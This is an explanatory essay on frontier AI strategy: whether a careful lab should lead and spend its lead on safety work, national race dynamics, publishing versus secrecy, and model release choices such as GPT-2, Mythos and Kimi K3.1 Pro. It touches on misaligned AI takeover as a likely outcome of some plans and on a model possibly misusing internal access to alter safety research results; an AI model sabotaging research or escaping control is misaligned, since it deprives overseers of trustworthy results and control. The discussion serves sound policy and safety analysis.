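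All of this assumes that Alder insists on staying ahead. It could instead let Birch pass, put all its resources into safety, and give the results to whoever builds the most powerful system. Greenblatt and Larsen call this option self-immolation and point out that it would show governments how seriously the company took the danger. Rivals might not use the safety methods properly, though the roadmap warns that this is a convenient belief for a leading company. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company is quite unlikely to agree to this option, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

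### When to spend it

An extra month is worth more at some stages than at others. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and Amodei compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

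Greenblatt and Larsen would have the leader wait even longer. It would keep going until its AIs were just capable enough to run AI development and safety research without people, assuming people could trust them to. It would then stop and spend most of its lead on making them trustworthy, keeping some in reserve so that the AIs would not have to rush once they took over the work.

Waiting before pausing lets researchers study the systems they will have to rely on and use those systems in their research. If AI triples a safety researcher's output, a four-month pause produces a year's work at the old rate. But the leader must first build AIs that may already be hard to control. Under the roadmap, the leader takes this risk to have more time at the end.

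This advice applies to one situation among several. In 2025 Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much time there would be for safety work, and labeled them by letter. Plan A has the most time, because governments agree to slow down together. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a version in which the United States and China delay until around 2040 the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody needs a lead under that plan, because it deliberately lets several companies in several countries reach similar levels so that no project gets overwhelmingly far ahead.

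Under Plan B, one government is determined to gain time and may sabotage its rivals to do so. Plan C relies only on a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. Under Plan D, the leading company won't slow down, and its safety staff do what they can.

The argument for leading is an argument for Plan C, but even the roadmap for carrying out that plan says that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". The roadmap describes itself as a rough draft, so this judgement is provisional. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is also at least as long as the longest lead that Plan C assumes.

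Even if Alder has a safe AI by the time its lead runs out, Birch's unsafe one can still cause a disaster. Unless Alder can prevent that, its lead has only postponed the danger. Alder could give Birch its safety method, which helps if the method is easy to use. If it's burdensome, a rival that is racing hard will refuse it. Greenblatt and Larsen list three other possibilities. Alder could keep outracing everyone, persuade governments to restrain its rivals, or stop them itself by sabotage or by seizing power.

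### Would others build it anyway?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It is hard to dispute that others would carry on if a single company stopped. If Anthropic had closed in October 2026, OpenAI would still have had a model as good as Anthropic's.

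The claim is weaker when applied to a whole country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It finds neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and it quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese companies are competing to make good models, and their best are only months behind, but that doesn't show that their government is racing towards superintelligence. The government might start if it became convinced that the United States was racing, and people who said that China would build superintelligence anyway would then have helped to make that true.

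Believing that the race is probably unstoppable is no reason to oppose stopping it. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) distinguishes trying to halt the race by international agreement from trying to make AI safe while the race continues. Someone who gives an agreement a 5% chance can work full-time on safety research and still sign a petition for the agreement. But if the race is probably unstoppable, a company can't expect to stop it merely by leaving.

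### Would the leader spend its lead?

Investors have a lot to lose if a leading company slows down. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Business customers were paying premium prices for models that topped most independent tests. If Anthropic used up its lead by slowing down, it would be asking those customers to pay the same prices for models that were no longer ahead.

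Anthropic's record so far, including the delay of Mythos, is some evidence that it might do so anyway. Amodei says that such choices have at times lost the company "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, repeats the objection that it sometimes had little choice. Axios partly credits the company's lead to its caution. If that is right, caution has so far made up for some of the ground it lost the company, so the record is a poor guide to what the company would do if caution meant losing first place.

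Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect a leader to show much restraint. Their responsible leader would slow down for several months, but they assume it would also lean towards continuing and accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve its chance of winning. They expect real companies to behave less reasonably than the plan recommends.

The advice to save the lead for the end makes good intentions hard to check. Until then, a company that plans to use its lead later and one that never will both work at full speed, and both can plausibly say that it is too early to stop.

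Most projects probably also believe that they are the careful one. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. The post doesn't show how common such people are, and commenters disagreed about how sincere their opponents were. But a sincere belief can be just as dangerous. If each of the five leading American companies thinks it is the safest, at least four are wrong, yet the saviour premium in Tan's model would make all five hurry.

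### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic depends more on influence than on saving up lead time. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt safety methods Anthropic publishes, good practices can attract staff other companies also want, and detailed reports on risk can help the public supervise the whole industry.

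Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few do, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

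The mechanism is believable, but the account comes from the head of the company that benefits, and it names neither the practices nor the rivals. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will mention whatever practice they think it wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. *Two Anthropics* (2026) adds that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, since regulators were pressuring all of them.

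Recruiting is also likely to spread some practices much better than others. A rival will copy a practice if it would rather adopt it than lose the recruits who care about it. Rivals might publish a report or admit an outside evaluator for this reason, but they probably wouldn't accept a six-month delay, and the argument for leading requires a delay.

Using a lead for influence also conflicts with using it to gain time. Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull others upwards with more force. The company has to stay ahead to keep that influence, but slowing down for safety work lets its rivals catch up. A company that values its influence will therefore always have a respectable reason to put off slowing down.

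Mowshowitz's main objection is that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other companies to be more responsible but also makes them compete harder to build it. This might be a good trade if Anthropic's standards were high enough, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". A company could also set an example from second place or a tie for first, and Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works to some extent from there. The only benefit to weigh against the extra speed is then the additional influence of being first. But a company can't easily aim for second place when it doesn't know what its rivals are about to release.

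### How much does competing speed others up?

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". How much this matters depends on how large the acceleration is compared with the lead.

Suppose Birch would build powerful AI in 36 months without competition from Alder, a careful project. Competition spurs Birch to do it in 30 months, and Alder does it in 24. If Alder uses its whole six-month lead for safety work before launching, powerful AI arrives after 30 months instead of 36. The world has six months less to prepare, but Alder has had six months to work on a finished system before Birch has one.

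That could be a good trade if Greenblatt and Larsen are right that safety work becomes much more productive towards the end. But Bostrom points out that institutions and ways of coordinating may also improve over the years, and a faster race gives them less time to do so. And Alder's entry would be difficult to defend if it had sped Birch up by twelve months and won a lead of only two months.

A company that starts developing frontier AI when many others already do probably speeds up development less than one that starts when there are few, because the others are already hurrying. But it is also less likely to get far enough ahead to have lead time it can use.

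### Leads large enough to dominate

A longer lead would let the leading project delay with less risk of being overtaken, but it would also give that project more power over everyone else. A project has a decisive strategic advantage when it is so far ahead that nobody else can stop it from achieving its aims. The faster AI improves, the shorter the lead needed for such an advantage. If capability doubled every two months, a one-year lead would make the leader's system 64 times as capable as its rival's.

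Bostrom distinguishes the possibility that a small group captures the future for its own benefit from the possibility that the world becomes a singleton, with one body at the top that can settle global disputes. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a world government in which everybody has a say. Bostrom sees some advantage in a singleton because, in a world of many independent powers, somebody may eventually release a weapon against which there is no defence. A leader could use its lead to bring about the coordination that prevents this, but other people would have little control over which kind of singleton they got.

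Bostrom is sceptical that it would be safer to have several equally capable AIs keeping each other in check. He argues that AIs built on similar designs could all share the same flaw, and that nothing guarantees they would check each other for our benefit. Competition among humans, for example, did little to help the other human-like species that once lived alongside them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should have a healthy lead in AI, so that it could "cash in" part of the lead for safety work and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The plan also assumes that China won't attack before the project is finished, and that the United States could then either intimidate the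 Chinese government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) goes further and argues that the assumptions used to justify a national race are reasons against one. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments would understand this and put their own survival first.

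On those assumptions, a state that was falling behind would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres before it was too late. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could race without much risk of attack. Its rivals might not realise what was coming, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals might still expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. A country whose lead is long enough to give it time for safety may therefore provoke its rivals into war.

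Winning would also be dangerous. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, because otherwise its rivals would keep up or step in. But methods for controlling it are most likely to fail at that speed. If the AI did stay under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

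War is the least certain of these dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. The danger would grow if AI were visibly improving very rapidly. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. If so, states have less reason to strike first and less reason to race for military advantage.

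Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States cares only about survival, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%, holding back would be safer.

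This works for a state that wants to be safe, but a government that valued supremacy enough would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states mainly seek security. But some who want to lead want more than security. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's 2024 proposal that democracies use AI "to achieve robust military superiority".

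A company that wants a few months for safety work, and has no interest in military power, can fairly reply that this argument doesn't apply to it. Its own staff may know its motives, but the Chinese government would see only the data centres and the rapidly improving models, and would also have to consider that the American government might take over the project once it succeeded.

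## Publishing research or keeping it secret

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how much the leading project shares. Published research helps rivals catch up, but it also lets outsiders find mistakes and see what the project is doing. Bostrom analysed this trade-off in 2017, when most leading AI companies still published freely. This section is about sharing knowledge of how to build and control AI systems. Releasing a finished model is a separate decision, since people can use a model without knowing how to make one.

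### Six kinds of openness

A project can publish its safety methods while keeping its code secret, or do the reverse, so Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately.

| Kind of openness | What the project discloses | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Algorithms and research findings | Good in the near term, but dangerous late in a race because it brings rivals closer |
| Code | The programs themselves | The same as for science |
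| Data | Training data | Much the same, with added privacy problems, though many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety methods | Known risks and ways to control AI | Good, if they don't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities | What systems can do, and forecasts | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals | Aims, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

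Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that papers and data were safer to share than code, because a paper alone rarely lets someone reproduce a result. That argument is weaker now that AI systems can do much of the programming. Krakovna also suggested publishing the part of the code that defines what an AI is trained to achieve, but not the part that makes it good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to build the system. This would help less than it seems, because a model can end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

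### How openness changes the outcome

Bostrom considers whether openness could speed up progress toward advanced AI, make the race to develop it closer, or allow more people to take part.

Bostrom gives the least weight to the speed of AI development, because a little more openness would probably change it only modestly. But faster progress could still outpace safety research. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so a general move towards openness would help capabilities research more. How bad this would be depends partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want the benefits of AI soon. People who give future generations equal weight have more reason to wait if waiting reduces the risk of disaster.

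Publishing research can also make the race closer, which matters more because it leaves the leader less room for safety measures that weaken its system. Suppose one project, Alder, has twice as much computing power as its rival, Birch, and secret algorithms that get four times as much out of each computer. Alder's system is then eight times as capable as Birch's. Alder could adopt a safety measure that made its system five times weaker and still be ahead. If it published the algorithms, it would keep only the twofold advantage from its computers, and the same measure would put it behind.

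Pausing becomes harder too. If capability doubles every six months, an eightfold advantage is an 18-month lead and a twofold advantage is a six-month lead. Nine months of control work at the end would fit into the longer lead but not the shorter one. The smaller advantage also makes a monopoly less likely, because customers and governments that dislike Alder's terms can turn to Birch.

When everyone has the same algorithms, power shifts towards whoever owns the most computers, which mostly means people and governments that are already rich. But openness can also help small groups. In a simple model that Bostrom gives, building AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r a year. A group of n researchers working for y years succeeds with probability

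(1 − exp(−rny))ᵏ.

If ry is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding each idea, and a group of ten has about a 63% chance. If five ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If four of the five are public, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Frontier research now needs so much computing power that a lone inventor seems unlikely to win, but the same arithmetic applies to a small company competing with a large one.

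The best argument for openness is that it allows more people to participate. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they soon find out if a system doesn't work, while an unsafe one may seem fine for years. Outsiders can correct this bias, and they may care more about the public than about the product. The argument is weaker for a project that is more careful than the outsiders it would attract, though Bostrom warns that most groups will believe they are the more careful ones.

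Bostrom concludes that projects should be open enough for outsiders to help with safety and supervise their plans. Sharing science and code may do more harm than good by making the race closer, at least near the end of development. Bostrom finds a close race easier to defend for someone concerned mainly with people alive today, because it makes it more likely that many people will share the benefits of AI.

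### When publication helps attackers

Criminals and hostile governments can also use published research. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

Published research helps an attacker most if the attacker is skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency with its own AI researchers may be above it, and an ordinary fraudster below it. Publishing a scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that hadn't quite reached it themselves, while publishing working code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper.

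Defenders benefit from publication only if they learn something new and can act on it. They usually can when the flaw is in software, because a programmer can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

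Like flaws in physical locks, the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits are often hard to fix. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. A program that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to run on ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

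Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the wider benefits of science, so their argument isn't a complete case for secrecy.

The reasoning about attackers also applies to rival projects. Publishing a method does little for a rival that would have found it within a month or that lacks the computers to use it. It gives the most help to projects that have the computers but would not have found the method soon, so it can increase the number of serious competitors.

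### One project's choice and a rule for everyone

If a single project publishes its methods, it gives up some of its lead, while its rivals can keep theirs secret. Bostrom thinks publishing would probably speed up progress, especially in basic research. A rule that made every project publish could slow progress instead. Companies invest in research partly because they can profit from knowing what others don't, and they might invest less under such a rule. But they would also waste less time repeating each other's work, and Bostrom leaves open which effect would be larger.

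A project could also publish early and become secretive later. Its early findings would have spread anyway by the time the race reached a dangerous stage, so the project would lose little by publishing them. But a project that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. For example, OpenAI's founders presented openness as a safeguard against concentrated power, but the company withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety.

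Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If ten groups have the same dangerous result and each publishes because it expects the others to, the result gets out even if all ten would rather it didn't. This is good advice for a field that is choosing its norms, but it helps less when rivals have already rejected a norm of withholding such results, because a project that holds back alone delays publication only until one of them publishes.

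### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it easier to hide misconduct. The forum post *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* warns that groups can use secrecy to gain advantages over competitors, raise their status or cover up corruption, and recommends clear limits on what is kept secret. Shevlane and Dafoe add that outsiders can't hold a laboratory to account for research they don't know about. An evaluator with confidential access can partly solve this, but outsiders must trust much of what the evaluator reports without being able to check it, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

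Secrets also leak, and rivals can make the same discoveries themselves. Krakovna points out that even verifying how much a company shares is difficult, so a rule requiring openness or secrecy would be hard to enforce. But temporary secrecy can still be useful. If a project needs six months to finish its safety work, keeping a discovery secret for seven months gives it enough time.

### Fission, 1939–1940

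In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep such results from Germany. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" to the idea.

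On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He promised to cable if the Americans decided to restrict publication. No cable had come by the time the French group published its discovery in March that fission does release neutrons. On 31 March Szilard's allies cabled a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that they got credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

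Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate with the secrecy plan. Joliot-Curie called it very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported on the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless, but Joliot-Curie decided to publish. In April the French group estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. German scientists soon alerted their government. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates a secret German meeting on fission to a week after the French paper appeared.

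Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. The French group also wanted credit, which would help it raise money for nuclear power. The request for secrecy came from two refugees without Fermi's public support. Fermi had written to Paris two days after Szilard's first letter and hadn't mentioned secrecy. In a later letter Joliot-Curie accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would have to include every laboratory able to do the work. The laboratories were in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each does best if all cooperate but loses out if it cooperates and others don't.

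Secrecy about fission research worked better in 1940. Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to withhold a paper describing what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. After two other physicists published a related discovery in June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without government involvement. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original dates.

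The two secrets differed in how hard they were to rediscover. Ord notes that once physicists knew about fission, three of them independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. The carbon result needed a difficult measurement, and Germany got it wrong. Weart suggests that publishing the correct result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication would at least have corrected a serious mistake, but Germany would still have needed an industrial effort like the American one, which at its peak employed a thousandth of the US population.

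A project that suddenly stops publishing on one subject may show its rivals which subject to investigate. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### MIRI's closed research

Bostrom's approval of sharing safety methods assumes that they won't reveal much about building more capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether they would. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually an expected benefit for safety. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018).

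A better understanding of how to control AI might only make AI more trustworthy, or it might also help people build more capable AI, and it could take years to find out which. Soares gave an example of each from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower limits for the result of a calculation, which makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning that can.

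Training with human feedback has made models better at following people's wishes, and it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. People compare a model's answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the technique. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times its size.

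MIRI also hoped that secrecy would help its researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty recruiting and raising money.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the main secret research project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was how MIRI had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. From 2023 MIRI prioritized policy and communications over research, according to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024).

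Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since most research this ambitious fails. It doesn't seem to have driven donors away either, as MIRI had received about $6.4 million in 2020 by the time of the announcement. But outsiders had little chance to spot mistakes early, and without the details they can't learn much from the failure. They also can't tell whether the work would have been dangerous to publish, so they can't judge the benefit of keeping it secret.

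### What companies published in 2016 and 2026

Around 2016, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. A good researcher elsewhere could follow much of this work, although the companies weren't completely open.

By 2026 the leading American companies had become much more secretive about how they built their best models. Even Anthropic's disclosure about the computing power behind its 2026 models gave only an upper limit for most of them. Chinese companies have often published more. DeepSeek, for example, described the training method behind its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models without publishing its method. The basic idea, like the chain reaction, was hard to keep secret once others knew it worked. Outsiders may more easily get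 the details of data and training wrong, as with the carbon measurement.

Mozilla's survey found that even companies that release weights don't fully disclose their training data. But companies have become more open about risks and capabilities. For example, Anthropic has published risk reports, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published loss curves in late 2026.

This is close to the pattern Bostrom recommended, with more openness about safety and less about science. But secrecy about training also protects the companies' profits, so the pattern isn't strong evidence that they are acting for Bostrom's reasons. Safety and scientific information also overlap, since evidence of how AI speeds up research interests both rivals and the public.

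### A method that improves both safety and capability

Suppose that Alder is again four months ahead of Birch and needs three months for safety work. It then discovers a training method that makes models more honest and training more efficient. Publishing the method would halve Alder's lead to two months, and Alder would cut its safety work short to stay ahead.

The table uses invented risks. Both companies eventually deploy, a disaster at either harms everyone, and the two risks are independent.

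| Alder's choice | Risk from Alder | Risk from Birch | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the method secret | 4% | 12% | 15.5% |
| Publish all of it | 7% | 8% | 14.4% |
| Publish only what improves safety | 4% | 8% | 11.7% |

Publishing everything is slightly better than secrecy here, because it lowers Birch's risk by more than it raises Alder's. Secrecy would be better if the lost time raised Alder's risk above about 8%. It would also be better if Birch used the efficiency gain but left out whatever made the model more honest, because that would raise the total to 18.2%.

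Birch might discover the method anyway. If there is a 50% chance that it will do so just as early, secrecy gives an average risk of about 15%. The possibility of rediscovery makes the choice matter less, but publishing is still better.

If publication allowed a third company to reach the frontier, and that company's risk were 8% like Birch's, the total risk would rise from 14.4% to 21.3%. Alder could avoid this increase by giving the method only to Birch, provided that Birch didn't pass it on. Szilard similarly wanted to circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories.

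The best option is to publish only what improves safety, but Alder often can't separate that from the rest when the research is a single training method. Alder could instead finish its own safety work and then publish everything, but Birch would then have only about a month to use the method before deploying, and retraining a large model may take longer.

Alder should also get someone else to check its estimates. It profits from secrecy whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, so it may be too ready to believe that publishing would be dangerous.

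## Releasing models, restricting them or keeping them internal

A company that keeps its methods secret still has to decide who may use the finished model. It can limit the model to its own staff, share it with chosen partners, sell access to it or release the weights for free. The more widely it shares the model, the less it can do if something goes wrong.

### From internal use to open weights

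Many models begin with internal deployment, in which a company uses the model itself. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. The company can then give access to selected partners, whom it can vet and bind by contract. With a paid interface, customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but the model stays on computers the company controls. Publishing the model's weights is the last step, because anyone with the hardware can then run the model without the company's knowledge.

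| Who has the model | What the company can still undo | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | It can switch the model off, but may go on using code and data the model produced | Little, unless staff talk or the company publishes results |
| Selected partners | It can end their access | That such abilities are possible, and whatever the partners reveal |
| Paying customers | It can withdraw the model, ban users or tighten the safeguards | How good the model is, and its answers, which they can use as training data |
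| Everyone (open weights) | Almost nothing | The whole working model, but not necessarily how to build the next one |

A company can pause between offering access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot offered access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so it had twelve days to reconsider. British and American government testers used a similar gap in July to measure the hacking skills of the previous model, Kimi K3. They published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), days before the weights came out. Such a gap protects people only if the company would cancel the release after a bad result.

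### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It published the weights of a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and tested ways of detecting machine-written text.

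Withholding the full-sized GPT-2 barely slowed anyone who wanted to copy it. OpenAI had published a paper describing the model, and in August two computer-science graduates from Brown University released their own version, estimating that the computing cost about $50,000. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics in 2019 accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making it harder for academics to check its work. Later models made GPT-2's prose look clumsy, and many people came to remember the episode as a false alarm. They were probably right about GPT-2 itself, since anyone could download an equivalent model from August 2019 and no great harm followed. The underlying fear was more justified for later, more fluent models, which spammers and propagandists did use.

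In 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. The company said this made misuse easier to stop. Keeping the weights private also let OpenAI sell access, so the safer choice was also the more profitable one.

### A model for defenders first

By April 2026 the danger was more concrete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a "striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic limited it to selected users doing defensive security work. People who maintain a program could use it to find and repair flaws before criminals had a model as capable.

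Limiting outside access to Mythos Preview did not address what the model might do inside Anthropic. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic considered whether a model could misuse its access within an organisation, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The company rated this risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales and kept rivals from training on the model's answers, but it didn't keep them from building something similar. AISI counts both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, among the largest jumps it has seen on long hacking tasks.

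In June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with added safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model in a different configuration. The company could therefore sell most of the model's abilities widely without offering the most dangerous ones to every customer. Fable's safeguards also cover the development of frontier language models, which may limit how much rivals can use it to speed up their own research.

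Selling Fable gave competitors something to copy, however. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling it on a large scale, according to the news site Forkast. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. Fable blocks hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking from them. But the results are weak evidence, because Kimi K3 would also have done badly if Moonshot hadn't trained it much on security.

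### Removing hacking from an open model

Moonshot faced the same danger with Kimi K3.1 Pro but planned to publish the weights, so it couldn't rely on vetting users or blocking requests and changed the training instead. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skills had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised on. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

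Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one on 81%.

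That is still a high score. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. The unfiltered successor had therefore improved by 57.2 percentage points, and filtering removed only a sixth of that improvement. But DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so filtering put Kimi K3.1 Pro behind a rival it would otherwise have outscored.

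Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). According to Maier, the company said its new model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's later tests are broadly consistent with this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulated network.

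Attackers can partly offset the filtering by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an 81% success rate within three attempts would mean a 42.5% chance on each attempt and a 94% chance of at least one success in five. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less. Someone with suitable data could also train the missing skills back in, which takes far less computing power than building a model.

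The precaution doesn't seem to have made the model a poor product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on one test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A company can probably accept this kind of safety tradeoff even in a close race, so Moonshot's decision is little evidence of whether it would accept a larger one.

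Moonshot argued that open models help defenders too, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A programme for selected partners may never reach a small hospital with a fifteen-year-old database. But the hospital also needs somebody to run the model and repair what it finds, and an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired. Almost seven months passed between Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview and the day anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the selected defenders had roughly that long before comparable skills became available to everyone.

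### The argument over open weights

Open weights greatly help researchers, who can use them to examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and be sure of testing the same version later, rather than just asking it questions through an interface. AISI worries about misuse, but it counts some kinds of safety research, private hosting and adapting a model to a particular task among the benefits of open models.

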